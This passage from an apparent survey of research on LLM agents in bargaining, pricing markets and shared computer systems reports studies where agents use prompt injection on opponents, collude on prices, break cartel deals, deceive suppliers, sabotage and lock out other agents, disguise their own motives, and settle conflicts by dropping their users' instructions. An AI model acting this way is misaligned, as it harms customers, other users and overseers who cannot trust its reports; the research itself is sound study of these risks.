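Conversation also affected the buyer's share. When two copies of GPT-5-mini could exchange only numerical offers, the buyer's share rose from 41.9% to 51.3%, so conversation had favored the seller. With Google's mid-tier and flagship models, the buyer's share fell when conversation was removed.

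### Knowing what the other side wants

When a sale has several terms, both sides can gain by trading one term for another. If a car buyer cares a lot about quick delivery and the seller hardly minds when the car is delivered, the seller can offer an earlier date in return for a higher price. But the seller has to know what the buyer values and ask for something in exchange.

In *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (2026), Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues at Salesforce tested this with a car sale that had ten terms, including price, delivery, warranty and color. They gave one side, both sides or neither a list that rated the other side's preferences as critical, important or flexible, and ran 100 negotiations per condition. Both agents were copies of Qwen3-235B-A22B, and the researchers repeated the experiment with DeepSeek-R1.

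When only the seller had the list, the buyer did better and the seller did worse than when neither had one. In its private reasoning, the seller usually identified the buyer's priorities correctly and early, but it then offered what the buyer wanted without consistently asking for enough in return. Giving both sides a list raised their combined score only slightly, from 1.096 to 1.148 on a scale where each side's best possible contract scores 1.

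The prompt stated the preferences, so these agents had less to infer than the players in hide-and-seek. The result is weak evidence about whether a model could discover preferences through conversation. It is stronger evidence of the second problem, difficulty acting on a correct belief, which Sobotka and colleagues also found in simple repeated games. Training that rewards helpfulness may contribute to this difficulty, since an assistant that learns what someone wants normally tries to provide it.

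Cosentino and colleagues also found that the first price anyone proposed predicted the final agreement much better than the agents' preferences did. When they then required agents to name something to give and something to ask for before every offer, individual offers looked more strategic, but the final agreements were no more efficient. An agent can make a sensible trade in one turn and still negotiate poorly overall, for instance by later giving back what it gained.

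### A scripted negotiator with hidden motives

In *Diagnosing LLM Negotiation Agents Beyond Deal Rate*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) use a test called TERMS-Bench, in which the agent negotiates against a scripted program. In each negotiation, the program has a hidden reservation price, a level of urgency and a stance (conciliatory, neutral or aggressive). Fixed probabilistic rules turn these into offers and messages, so the researchers can calculate the best possible play and compare the agent's play with it.

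The program has six versions. In four of them, its offers depend mainly on either its hidden motives or the agent's recent behavior, and its messages either reveal its stance or don't, with one version for each combination. The fifth makes noisy offers and gives weak clues. The sixth is adversarial. It bargains hard, sends messages that apply pressure and is more likely to take an aggressive stance.

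The main score is the agent's average share of the surplus when a deal is possible, which equals its deal rate multiplied by its average share in completed deals. An agent that closes 98% of possible deals and gets 30% of the surplus in them scores 29.4%, while one that closes 90% and gets 50% scores 45% despite its lower deal rate. Among the 13 models tested, the frontier models closed nearly all possible deals but differed in how much surplus they got, how well they used clues in messages and how accurate their beliefs were.

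Comparing an agent's scores across the versions can show where it is weak. If it earns no more against a program whose messages reveal its stance than against one whose messages don't, it is probably ignoring the information in the messages. A low score against the adversarial version is harder to interpret, because that version changes prices, language and motives together, and even perfect play may earn less against a tougher bargainer. The gap between the agent's score and the best possible score against the same opponent is therefore more informative than the drop in its score between versions.

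Zhang and colleagues can also test whether an agent does poorly because it misjudges the program's hidden motives or because it makes poor use of what it knows, much as Xie and colleagues did with GPT-5.4. They give the agent the correct probabilities for those motives, or reveal the motives outright, and measure how much its results improve.

### Pressure, tricks and instructions

Some tactics work only because the opponent is a language model. *Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro, Caosun and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition in which people wrote prompts for agents that then took part in more than 180,000 negotiations. In one negotiation, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *未来买东西不用自己砍价？* (2026), an agent tried to make its opponent reveal private information through prompt injection, which means hiding instructions in a message in the hope that the other model will obey them.

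Ruthless agents did not do best in the competition, MIT Sloan reports, though many entrants had expected them to. This is consistent with o3's success with high opening prices, because an agent can open high and still concede enough to close the deal. An agent that refuses to concede may get excellent terms from a compliant opponent but nothing from a firm one. The competition, like the Axelrod tournaments that inspired it, scored agents on their results against both kinds of opponent.

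Appeals for sympathy may also work. *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* cites earlier research on feigned desperation, and a study that lists concessions made out of "artificial empathy" among the financial risks of automated deals. A human negotiator may reasonably give up some money to help someone in need, but an agent spending someone else's money cannot check whether the need is real, and the opposing program can use the same story in every negotiation.

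### Training a better negotiator

The same paper describes how its researchers trained a buyer, Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct-2507, against a seller built on the same model. For products on which both sides could profit, the reward was the buyer's share of the surplus:

reward = (buyer's limit − price) / (buyer's limit − seller's cost)

When the buyer's limit was $50 and the seller's cost was $30, a price of $35 earned the buyer 0.75. Walking away earned 0, and offering more than the limit earned −1. A program blocked any sale below the seller's cost, so the buyer could not profit from a seller that mistakenly agreed to one.

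Before training, the buyer opened with offers close to its own limit, which gave away most of the surplus at once. In the first 12 training steps, it learned to open much lower. Between steps 12 and 20, its offers were so low that many negotiations ended without a deal. This could not last under the reward, because a buyer that raises its share from 0.5 to 0.75 gains nothing if its deal rate falls to two thirds (0.75 × 2/3 = 0.5). The buyer then learned to support its low offers with persuasion and to concede when necessary, and its results improved again.

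The trained buyer got more surplus than frontier models over ten times its size, and it kept its advantage against stronger sellers and sellers prompted to be hostile. The general models tended to treat reaching an agreement as the goal, which an opponent can exploit by threatening to leave. The trained buyer had learned to prefer no deal to one above its limit. This kind of training made the buyer a tougher negotiator, but it also made it similar to an opponent trained to play a best response.

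The choice of reward seems to matter a good deal. Bergemann and colleagues trained smaller Qwen3 models in two stages. Imitating negotiations by DeepSeek-R1 roughly doubled the models' share of the surplus but led to fewer deals. Reinforcement learning against GPT-4.1 then restored the number of deals but reduced the models' share of the surplus. The researchers attribute this to a reward that did not distinguish sensible refusals from bad agreements, and suggest an explicit penalty when a model breaks its own limit. The 30-billion-parameter buyer was trained with such a penalty, but it also differed in size, opponent and training method.

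*Strategic Bargaining in Multi-Buyer Markets* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studies a seller that negotiates privately with several buyers but can't send enough messages to pursue every conversation to the end. General models tended to concentrate on the buyer with the highest early bid. If one buyer opens at $40 but would pay at most $50, and another opens at $30 but would pay up to $90, that approach favors the wrong buyer. After reinforcement learning, the seller tested more buyers before committing and earned more than frontier models did.

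### Real people with unequal agents

In December 2025, 69 Anthropic employees let Claude agents buy and sell their belongings for a week (Anthropic, *Project Deal*, 2026). Claude interviewed each person about what they wanted, and the agents then negotiated without further human involvement. Anthropic ran four copies of the market and carried out the trades from one, in which the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000. In two of the others, each person had an even chance of getting Claude Opus 4.5 or the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 as their agent.

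Opus got its users better terms than Haiku did. Its users completed about two more deals each. On average, they sold the same item for $2.68 more and bought it for $2.45 less, which are large differences in a market with a median price of $12. In one case, one buyer paid the seller $65 for a broken bicycle when Opus sold it and $38 for the same bicycle when Haiku did.

Anthropic also reports that Opus sellers sold items for an average of $24.18 to Haiku buyers and $18.63 to Opus buyers. That $5.55 gap is more than twice the estimated effect of the buyer's model on the price of the same item, so part of it probably comes from differences in what the two groups bought.

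People did not seem to notice when they had the weaker agent. They rated the fairness of the two models' deals almost identically, at 4.05 and 4.06 on a seven-point scale where 4 is balanced. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their Opus results and 11 their Haiku results. Chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven about a third of the time, but a sample this small could easily miss a moderate preference for Opus.

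Asking an agent to bargain hard had no clear effect. Aggressive sellers got about $6 more per item, but they had also asked for higher prices in their interviews, and this accounted for nearly all of the difference.

In the sequel, Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026), employees in six offices had agents trade books for them. Anthropic reran each market dozens of times with different models and instructions, and again found that the model mattered more than the instructions. The largest problem was that agents knew too little about the people they represented. After a five-minute chat, an agent could tell which of two books its user preferred 61% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

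Instructions did make some difference in this experiment. 凤凰网, citing the Financial Times, reports that agents told to be tough and unsparing did slightly better, and that some cooperative agents accepted books their users wanted less so that everyone would get one. A user who cared only about getting a good book might have objected. According to the same report, Anthropic is now working on norms for negotiations between models, including how often an agent should consult its user and how suspicious it should be of the other side.

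## Agents in simulated markets and shared computer systems

A buyer wants a lower price and a seller wants a higher one, but two rival sellers would both like the price to rise, at their customers' expense.

### A market with two producers

Suppose two firms sell the same product, production costs nothing, and the price equals 15 minus their combined output. A firm that produces *x* while its rival produces *y* earns *x*(15 − *x* − *y*), which is highest when *x* = (15 − *y*)/2. In equilibrium, each firm's output is the best reply to the other's, so both produce 5. A cartel would maximize the firms' combined profit by producing 7.5 in total and splitting that output between them.

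| | Output: A, B | Price | Profit: A, B | Customers' gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equilibrium | 5, 5 | 5 | 25, 25 | 50 |
| Cartel | 3.75, 3.75 | 7.5 | 28.1, 28.1 | 28.1 |
| A betrays the cartel | 5.625, 3.75 | 5.625 | 31.6, 21.1 | 43.9 |

The customers' gain is the difference between the most they would have paid and what they paid. The cartel raises the firms' combined profit by 6.25 and reduces the customers' gain by 21.9.

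The firms face a prisoner's dilemma. A firm that betrays the cartel gains 3.5 in that round. If its rival then returns to the equilibrium output for good, the betrayer loses 3.1 in every later round. This threat is enough to sustain the cartel when the chance of another round is above about 53%.

### From rivalry to joint profit

In *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (Yao, Chen and Zhang, 2026), two Gemini Pro agents played this game. Both began by producing 5. In round two, one agent cut its output to 4, which lowered its own profit from 25 to 24 and raised its rival's to 30. The rival then cut its output too, and by round five both produced 3.75, the cartel output, without exchanging a message. Yao and colleagues call this the social optimum, but it is optimal only if we count just the two agents' profits.

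The researchers then took control of one side. In round six, they raised its output to 5.625, the most profitable betrayal, and the Gemini agent retaliated by producing 5. When they cut their side's output to 2.5, the agent went back to 3.75.

Yao and colleagues attribute the cooperation largely to a concern for fairness, which they found in the agents' written reasoning. They model an agent as if it maximised its own profit plus θ times its rival's, with a penalty for unequal outputs. Without the penalty, an agent that produces *x* when its rival produces *y* has an implied weight of θ = (15 − 2*x* − *y*)/*y*, which is 0 in equilibrium and 1 in the cartel. For the agent that cut its output to 4 in round two, the implied weight was 0.4. But the formula assigns a weight to any choice, so it can't distinguish a fair-minded agent from a patient, selfish one. Play near the end of the game looks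 more like patient self-interest. One agent raised its output to 4.5 in round nine, and in the final round an agent produced 5.25, the most profitable response to 4.5.

The result also depends heavily on the prompt. The table combines tests from the quantity game and a second game, in which agents bid for shares of a resource.

| Instruction | Result |
|---|---|
| Maximise profit in this round only | Play moves to the equilibrium |
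| Maximise total profit over all the rounds | Agents change their choices slowly, and the outcome depends on where they start |
| No information about the number of rounds | Play is unstable and varies a lot between models |
| Maximise the total over ten rounds, with a hint that low bids help everyone | Agents settle close to the highest joint payoff |

Along with the hint, the prompt in the last row told the agent to signal with a low bid, match a low bid from the opponent and punish a high one. Success under that prompt shows that the model can carry out a cooperative strategy, but not that it would think of one itself. Yao and colleagues do not state whether the agents in the five-round example had a similar hint.

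With more than two agents, cooperation also required each agent to see what every other agent did. When agents saw only total output, they acted erratically, although a firm needs only that total to calculate its profit and best reply. Yao and colleagues take this as further evidence of fairness, since an agent can't compare itself with rivals it can't see. However, this version also hid the number of agents, which an agent needs to work out its share of a cartel's output.

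### High prices without an agreement

*Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024) found that LLM agents divided up the market in a game where they chose quantities of several products to sell. In the best-known experiment on collusion, from *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024), two GPT-4 agents instead set prices for similar products over 300 rounds. Each agent saw the prices, its own sales and its own profits from the last 100 rounds, and wrote notes for its next turn. The agents could not send messages, and they were instructed to seek long-run profit, with no mention of cooperation or retaliation.

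Prices rose above the equilibrium level under both prompts, each tested in 21 runs. One prompt repeated that the agent should protect profits, and under it the two firms earned nearly as much as a single monopolist would have. The other prompt added that pricing below the competitor usually sells more, and it led to lower prices, though still above equilibrium. When asked, agents given the first prompt already knew that undercutting usually sells more, so the wording probably changed their priorities rather than their knowledge.

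The agents' notes sometimes mentioned avoiding a price war. To test whether such notes affected prices, Fish and colleagues returned to early rounds of finished games and replaced an agent's notes with a sentence about avoiding price wars. Across 3,024 such edits, the agent's next price rose by an average of about 5% of the monopoly markup, the gap between the monopoly price and cost. Sentences about undercutting lowered the price by about the same amount. The edits also erased some of the agent's other notes, but that alone couldn't explain why prices rose with one kind of sentence and fell with the other. This is stronger evidence that written reasoning influences a move than the correlations in the prisoner's dilemma studies are.

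The agents also responded to each other's prices, but only mildly. A competitor's price cut of $1 was followed in the next round by a cut of about 10 cents under the first prompt and about 2 cents under the second. A tit-for-tat strategy would have matched the whole dollar. These are averages over ordinary price movements, so the agents may have reacted more strongly to a large cut.

GPT-4 is now an old model, but Fish and colleagues have since found that their results hold for GPT-5.2 at high reasoning effort. They also hold when the two firms use different pricing algorithms.

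### What sellers see, and whom they face

High prices are harder to maintain when the products are identical and the cheapest seller gets every customer. The equilibrium price is then close to cost, and most standard learning algorithms reach it, though some take millions of rounds. Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026) tested LLM agents in such a market in *How language model agents reshape price competition*. Agents that saw a full record, including the rival's prices, and set a new price every round kept prices high when they played copies of themselves. Agents that saw only a summary of their own results and updated their pricing every 25 rounds moved their prices close to cost.

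To find the cause, Bichler and colleagues changed one feature at a time in a market with slightly different products. Hiding the rival's prices and summarising the record had the largest effects, while the form of the agent's answer mattered little. Individual runs varied widely, so the sizes of these effects are uncertain. The effect of hiding prices fits the erratic play that Yao and colleagues saw when agents knew only total output, since a seller has trouble keeping up a tacit agreement with a rival it can't observe.

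The agent with the full record did much better against some opponents than others. Most of these results come from single runs.

| Opponent's pricing method | LLM agent's share of total profit |
|---|---|
| Learns slowly from its own profits (Exp3) | 63% |
| Raises its price one step after a sale, lowers it after no sale | About 50% |
| Forecasts the agent's price and plays the best reply | 46% |
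| Works out what every possible price would have earned (coin betting) | 29% |

The agent matched the second opponent's price exactly from round three onward. The opponent counted each tie as a sale and raised its price, and the agent followed. By round 21 both charged the maximum, so neither seller exploited the other, but customers paid more. The coin-betting program stayed just below the agent's high price and took most of the sales. After about 200 rounds, the agent gave up on keeping its price high, and prices fell. A rival that quickly works out how to undercut an agent can therefore exploit its attempts to lead prices upward.

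Over 2,000 rounds against each of four standard learners, the agents with summaries earned 71% to 72% of the profit by undercutting them while they were still experimenting with high prices. A business could therefore gain from using an LLM even where prices stay competitive.

### Agreements and broken agreements

Sellers that can talk can agree on prices directly, without having to infer one another's intentions from prices. In Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), groups of three to eight agents with the same wholesale cost each tried to maximise their own profit. With a private channel, they began discussing cooperation almost immediately and had agreed on minimum prices by round three. Without any direct channel, they matched one another's prices to the penny on a public listings board.

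Anthropic describes both results as collusion, but the evidence for the first is stronger. Sellers with identical costs would also charge identical prices if they were competing fiercely. Testing for collusion therefore requires knowing how far prices were above cost, and Anthropic gives no figures for that.

An agent can also use an agreement to undercut its competitors. Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents in business simulations, has models run competing vending machines for a simulated year. In a July 2026 game, Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 could email one another. According to a TechCrunch account quoted by Reece (2026), all three bought drinks at $1.50, and Sol proposed that nobody sell for less than $2.15. When the others agreed, Sol cut its price to $2.14.

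That one-cent cut reduced Sol's profit per bottle from 65 to 64 cents, so it paid off if sales rose by more than about 1.6%. A seller that undercuts a shared price by a cent may take most of its rivals' customers, which makes price floors attractive to propose and hard to keep. In the quantity game, by contrast, betraying the cartel raises a firm's profit by only 12.5% in that round. Vending Times reports that Opus 5 broke 11 agreements, Sol two and Kimi one.

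Results from this simulation change quickly from one model version to the next. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) found that Claude Opus 4.8 still joined price cartels, but less than earlier models had. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reported that in games against Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, only Claude Fable 5 initiated price collusion. It also formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs of the company's other business simulations. In Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026), none of the three newer models colluded, though all of them deceived their suppliers. The three met in only four games, so they might still collude with other rivals or in a longer series.

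Telling agents not to collude does not reliably prevent collusion. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Social Intelligence Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems*, found that sellers could drift into charging high prices without a communication channel, and that warnings in the prompt often failed to stop them. In another simulation, agents competed for cheap computing time, and two agents could move each other ahead in the queue while the rest waited. Huang and colleagues argue that the rules of the system have to make such behavior unprofitable, for example through audits.

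### When the opponent is a copy

Agents built on the same model tend to make similar choices in similar situations. Anthropic reports that 18 of 30 agents working on a game independently chose the name "mvp-game-loop" for their code branch. In an iterated prisoner's dilemma with communication, copies settled on the same strategy and then all defected at the same time, which sharply reduced their scores.

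A player who defects gets 5 points only if the opponent is still cooperating. A copy of that player with the same information will probably think of defecting at the same moment, in which case both get 1. Suppose the opponent makes the same choice as the player with probability *r*. At the standard payoffs, a player who cooperates can expect 3*r* points, and a player who defects can expect *r* + 5(1 − *r*) = 5 − 4*r*. Cooperating has the higher expected score when *r* is above 5/7, or about 71%.

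Decision theorists disagree about whether a player should reason this way. The player's choice doesn't cause the copy's choice, and defecting earns 1 or 2 points more whichever move the copy makes. A developer doesn't face this puzzle, because it sets the behavior of all the copies at once. If the copies all act alike, the developer can only choose between 3 points each for cooperating and 1 point each for defecting.

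The copies in Anthropic's experiment evidently did not cooperate on these grounds. They may have overlooked that the others would plan the same betrayal. Or, if they knew which round was the last, they could have defected together through ordinary backward induction. Anthropic does not report when they defected.

Similarity causes a different problem when agents need to act differently from one another. Two copies choosing between two free time slots will always collide if they always pick the same one, but only half the time if each picks at random. Models are poor at random choice without a tool, as Foster found in matching pennies. In one of Anthropic's tests, agents shared a job queue with limited capacity and had no other way to coordinate. They set up programs that tried to submit jobs 30 times a second. Because the whole group did this, the queue became nearly useless, and in one run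 the system accepted only 117 of 2.4 million requests.

Deployed agents will usually differ from each other more than these copies did, because their owners give them different instructions, tools and histories. A good score in self-play is weak evidence of how an agent will behave with unfamiliar partners, which is a reason to test it with some.

### Listening to a source that lies

Agents that rely on one another's reports also have to decide whom to believe. Anthropic tested this with a listener that made 10 to 15 decisions about a world it could not see, such as which of two routes to take. Four scripted scouts each reported on part of that world, and one of them lied at a fixed rate. The prompt did not warn the listener about the lying, but the scouts' reports overlapped, so lies eventually contradicted honest reports. If one scout calls a road fast and two others call it slow, the listener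 has reason to doubt the first scout's later reports.

Newer models generally did better. As the lies became more frequent, Claude Mythos 5 still chose the right route about 85% of the time, while the Sonnet models fell to about 62%. This liar was an easy opponent because it never adapted. A strategic liar could tell the truth until an important decision came up, or avoid subjects on which another scout could contradict it.

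More suspicion alone would not solve the problem. The listener in the route test had to discount a source that disagreed with the others, but in a second test, groups of four agents had to take a lone dissenter seriously. Each group chose between two options, such as two job candidates. The facts that all four agents knew favored the wrong option, and the facts favoring the right one were each known to only one agent. Groups of Mythos 5 agents chose correctly in about 85% of 400 episodes, and groups of the other models in only 17% to 36%. A single agent with all the facts was right nearly every time.

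### Three agents with incompatible tasks

Behavior that Anthropic had seen in real deployment inspired its last experiment. Three copies of a model each had to rewrite the same program, which ran on a shared machine, in a different programming language. The copies started with no information about each other. Anthropic ran 120 four-hour episodes per model and sorted them by how the conflict ended.

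| Ending | What happened |
|---|---|
| Force | One agent shut the others out |
| Passivity | All but one agent refused to continue |
| Truce | All the agents agreed on a way to resolve the conflict |
| Unsettled | The conflict was still going on at the end |

Agents running on every model quickly began to treat obstruction by other agents as deliberate. They sabotaged the others' work while protecting and sometimes disguising their own. Most episodes with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.6 ended by force or remained unsettled, while 98% of those with Mythos 5 ended in a truce.

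The 98% figure covers only the final outcome, so it makes Mythos 5 look more peaceful than it was. In some episodes, Mythos 5 and the earlier Mythos Preview ended the conflict by force, then reversed their actions and agreed to a truce. Anthropic notes that more capable models can also take forceful action faster. Even a temporary lockout could have been harmful if the other agents had been doing urgent work.

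The agents' first mistake was to misjudge whom they faced. When an agent finds its work undone, the cause could be a saboteur or a colleague with different orders. Defending the work may be sensible against a saboteur, but with a colleague it is better to stop and ask the people who gave the orders. Since the other agents were copies of it, an agent could have guessed their situation by asking what would make it act as they did. In the successful episodes, agents recognised that the others had conflicting instructions, and many apologised, cleaned up and asked for a human to step in.

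Agents can also make a truce without consulting their users. In several Mythos 5 episodes, the agents settled their conflict with a contest to see which language performed best. In one, the agent assigned Rust privately reasoned that Rust would probably win and that it should not appear to be choosing the measure for that reason. The other two agents lost and abandoned their users' instructions, although no user had agreed to the contest.

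### Evidence from real deployment

The documented cases from outside the laboratory are less dramatic or harder to interpret. In PHP Boy Scout's *They share a disk* (2026), a developer who runs a dozen agent sessions on one machine describes losing an hour to a change the developer had not written, then building an alarm to show which session was interfering with which. The interference arose because several agents were writing to the same disk, not because any were hostile. collusion.wiki's *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board* describes about 18,000 posts by agents that identified themselves as OpenAI's and used a public wiki to share answers to their tasks. Those agents were helping one another in a way their developer had not intended, which is closer to collusion than to conflict. In Anthropic's Project Deal, agents traded real belongings, but the market lasted only a week.

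Companies have started to use generative AI for pricing. Fish and colleagues name Delta, Virgin Atlantic and Xianyu, Alibaba's second-hand marketplace. They also cite research in which markups grew faster at firms that adopted AI pricing. That research covers AI pricing in general, and markups can grow without collusion, for instance when software identifies customers willing to pay more. None of this evidence shows LLM sellers colluding in a real market.

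Simulations show that models can reach high prices or escalate a conflict without instructions to do so, but they can't show how often deployed agents will, a limit that TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) also notes. In most of the pricing experiments, the number of sellers, their costs and the demand for their products stay fixed. Real cartels are harder to maintain because they face new competitors, changing costs and the risk of prosecution. Collusion could also be easier in real markets, because agents there may be able to send each other messages, while those in Fish and colleagues' experiments could communicate only through prices.

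To learn whether an agent will keep prices high, an auditor would need to run it against several kinds of rival, using the same market records it will use in practice. Asking the model isn't enough. When Fish and colleagues asked ChatGPT whether it would lead a merchant to collude with other sellers, its answer was no, although GPT-4 agents had kept prices high in their experiment. Inspecting the model and its prompt isn't enough either, because Bichler and colleagues turned high prices into competitive ones largely by changing the information the agent received.

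## How to design and check an evaluation

Small changes in how an evaluation describes the game to the agent can reverse the result. *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* (Ye, Cao and colleagues, 2026) measured this with ten-round prisoner's dilemmas at the standard payoffs. GPT-5.2 and three other models played copies of themselves and four scripted opponents (tit-for-tat, random, always cooperate and always defect), 30 times per condition. The researchers changed one part of the prompt at a time: the persona (a description of the character the model should play), the wording of the rules, or the layout of the record.

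### One persona in three formats

Ye and colleagues wrote the same persona as prose, as a bulleted list and as a table. It described a strategic player who maximises long-term payoff, looks for patterns to exploit and stays competitive.

| Format | GPT-5.2's cooperation with an always-cooperator | With a copy of itself |
|---|---|---|
| Prose | 100% | 98% |
| Bulleted list | 73% | 23% |
| Table | 0% | 97% |

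The middle column follows from the payoffs. Against an always-cooperator, GPT-5.2 averaged 2.00 points a round more with the table than with the prose. That is the full difference between defecting and cooperating, so it must have defected in essentially every round with the table and in none with the prose. The last column comes from the team's follow-up study, which found the 75-point drop between copies.

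A researcher would conclude that GPT-5.2 never exploits a trusting partner if they used the prose persona, but that it always does if they used the table. Compared with the table, the list made the model less cooperative against a copy of itself but more cooperative against the script.

The format may not explain all of this. In round one there is no record of earlier moves, so the model can't use them to tell a script from a copy. With the table, it opened by defecting against the script, but it must usually have opened by cooperating with its copy, because its cooperation rate there passed 90%. Unless the two studies' runs differed, the prompts for the two kinds of game must have differed in some other way. The published templates show one difference, which is that the record uses "Opponent" for the other side in games against scripts and "Other agent" in games between copies.

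Other models reacted to different changes. The next table, from the follow-up by Ye and colleagues, shows the change in cooperation between copies, in percentage points.

| Change to the prompt | Claude Haiku 4.5 | GPT-5.2 | DeepSeek V3.2 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persona from prose to list | −78 | −75 | −1 | −36 |
| Persona from prose to table | −14 | −1 | −8 | −36 |
| Rules that call defection exploitation | +1 | +19 | +2 | −9 |
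| Layout of the record (largest difference) | 3 | 6 | 1 | 14 |

The layout of the record mattered least, but Gemini's 14-point difference is consistent with anything from no effect to a sizeable one. A result that is not statistically significant does not show that a model is insensitive to a change.

The baseline also seems to have changed between experiments. The persona test and the wording test both appear to start from the prose persona with the standard rules. In the persona test, GPT-5.2 cooperated 98% of the time under those conditions. In the wording test, the moral wording raised cooperation by 19 points, which is possible only if the baseline was 81% or lower. A gap that large is unlikely to be due to chance. A program also recorded any answer it could not read after one retry as a defection, so formatting failures would be counted as selfish choices.

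Even the audit's conclusions changed when the team repeated part of it. Both studies include a simulated social network of 100 agents. In the first, showing GPT-5.2 agents more posts made them interact more with like-minded agents, while making them active more often had no significant effect; the follow-up found the reverse.

Ye and colleagues recommend that researchers write down the claim, and what would count as preserving it, before they see any results. They also separate changes that are part of the claim from changes that should not matter. For example, if cooperation depends on whether the rules use moral language, the claim holds only for the wording tested, while the finding is about the prompt if cooperation collapses when a paragraph is turned into a list.

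### Personas that contain a strategy

*How Personas Can Influence Agents to Play Split or Steal* (Leon, Rodrigues and colleagues, 2026) varied the content of the persona instead of its format. The researchers invented 20 Portuguese characters and gave them to four small open models. Each character played 15 rounds against GPT-4.1 mini. In every round, both sides sent a message and then chose to split or steal, with standard prisoner's dilemma payoffs.

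Both sides split in about 74% of rounds. Phi-4 14B and Ministral 3 3B split every time in most sessions, so the characters had little effect on them. The two Gemma models varied more. Across all four models, characters the study classed as prosocial or principled cooperated most consistently, and those classed as analytical exploited their partner most often.

This is weak evidence about personality, because many of the descriptions include a strategy. One character refuses to exploit anyone, even to its own disadvantage, and another retaliates if betrayed, so a model that plays them as written is following instructions. The analytical group contains only two characters, one of whom prefers risky, high rewards to safety. The design also works out to one session for each combination of character, model and temperature setting, so the analytical group's result is based on 16 sessions.

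The partner adds another uncertainty. GPT-4.1 mini had instructions about how to talk but not about how to play, so it may have treated the characters differently because of what they wrote. Ministral often announced its choice in its message, so the partner could respond to it in advance. Leon and colleagues suggest giving the partner a fixed strategy while keeping its style of conversation the same.

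### Why studies disagree about the last round

The main prisoner's dilemma studies seem to disagree about whether models defect in the last round, when nobody can retaliate. In the games run by Pal and colleagues, four of five models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, always cooperated in that round. Affonso found that Gemini 3 Pro never did and that Claude Opus 4.6 did 57% of the time. At least four differences between the studies could contribute to these different results.

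Google's newer models may really play differently from its older ones. The explanations that Gemini 3 models wrote mention trust and reputation through round nine, then strategy and defection, so these models evidently took the end of the game into account. But model version can't explain all of the difference between the two studies, because Llama 3.3 70B took part in both and cooperated in every round of one but in only 20% of its decisions in the other.

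**Opponents.** Pal and colleagues' models reached the last round after nine rounds of mutual cooperation, whereas Affonso's Opus 4.6 faced a range of scripts, some of which had been defecting. Over the whole game, Opus 4.6 cooperated after 92.8% of cooperative moves and 4.5% of defections. If it treated the last round like any other, and 59% of its opponents had cooperated in round nine, it would cooperate 57% of the time. Opus 4.6 may therefore play the last round the same way as Claude Sonnet 4, which cooperated every time in Pal and colleagues' study but met only cooperative partners. To compare the two, researchers need the rate of last-round cooperation when the opponent cooperated in the round before.

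**Prompt and game.** Pal and colleagues asked models for one letter, while Affonso's models wrote out some reasoning first. Affonso's last-round figures also cover games other than the prisoner's dilemma. In *When Numbers Start Talking* (2026), last-round cooperation varied with each player's assigned personality and the kind of message the players could send. For Mistral Large, natural-language messages lowered last-round cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma.

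**Number of trials.** In Pal and colleagues' study, each model made only six last-round decisions, counting both sides of its game against itself. A model that defects in a third of last rounds would still cooperate all six times about 9% of the time. Affonso's figure for Opus 4.6 comes from 72 games, so its margin of error is about 11 percentage points either way.

A small experiment could separate the effects of model version and prompt. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro would each play against a tit-for-tat opponent under both studies' prompts, with 100 games per combination. If the newer model defected at the end of the game under both prompts and the older one under neither, the difference would be due to the model version. If both models' behavior changed with the prompt, the apparent difference between generations would be due to the studies' different prompts.

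### Famous games and unfamiliar ones

A model that recognises the prisoner's dilemma can repeat published advice about it. The simplest precaution is to rename the moves. *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (2026) calls them Blue and Yellow and never names the game. Its prompt still describes a repeated game with two options, in which each player gets 3 points if both choose Blue, so a model could recognise the game from its structure. The new labels and the order of the options can also bias the model's choices, which is a reason to shuffle both.

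Changing the payoffs is a stronger test because it can make the usual advice wrong. Suppose the reward for defecting against a cooperator rises from 5 points to 7 and the other payoffs stay the same. Over ten rounds against tit-for-tat, cooperating nine times and then defecting now earns 34 points, but alternating between the two, starting with cooperation, earns 38. A model that finds this pattern is probably calculating, while one that plays the familiar strategy may be repeating it from memory or may have failed to look for a better one.

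Models often fail to adjust when the payoffs or the chance of another round change. *Playing Against the Machine* (2026) describes earlier work in which LLMs cooperated at high rates, mostly by cooperating unconditionally or playing tit-for-tat, and hardly responded to either factor. But a model that does respond to new payoffs may not be reasoning about them. Han and colleagues found that models changed their play when every payoff was multiplied by the same number, even though this leaves the best reply unchanged. A good test therefore includes a second version that changes the payoffs without changing the best reply.

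Using a new game avoids most of the published advice, but models may play it badly. In *ALPHA-KITTEN* (Ananda Kumar, 2026), two LLMs played the card game Exploding Kittens against programs trained for it. Players draw from a shuffled deck, and whoever draws the one exploding card without a card to defuse it loses. The LLMs received the same information as the programs, in words, but won only 10.5% (Qwen3-30B-A3B) and 13.3% (Gemma 4 31B) of their games.

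One powerful move lets a player who owes extra turns pass them to the opponent with two more added. The trained programs did this in 31.9% of their attacks, and a player choosing at random did it in about 6%. Gemma did it in 3.7% and Qwen in 0.6%, although the prompt included the rule. An LLM can thus lose an unfamiliar game because it doesn't apply the rules, however well it understands its opponent. Researchers can check for this by asking the LLM about the rules and by including positions where the best move doesn't depend on the opponent. The game also stops being new once its rules and results enter the training data.

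### Games won and rivals beaten

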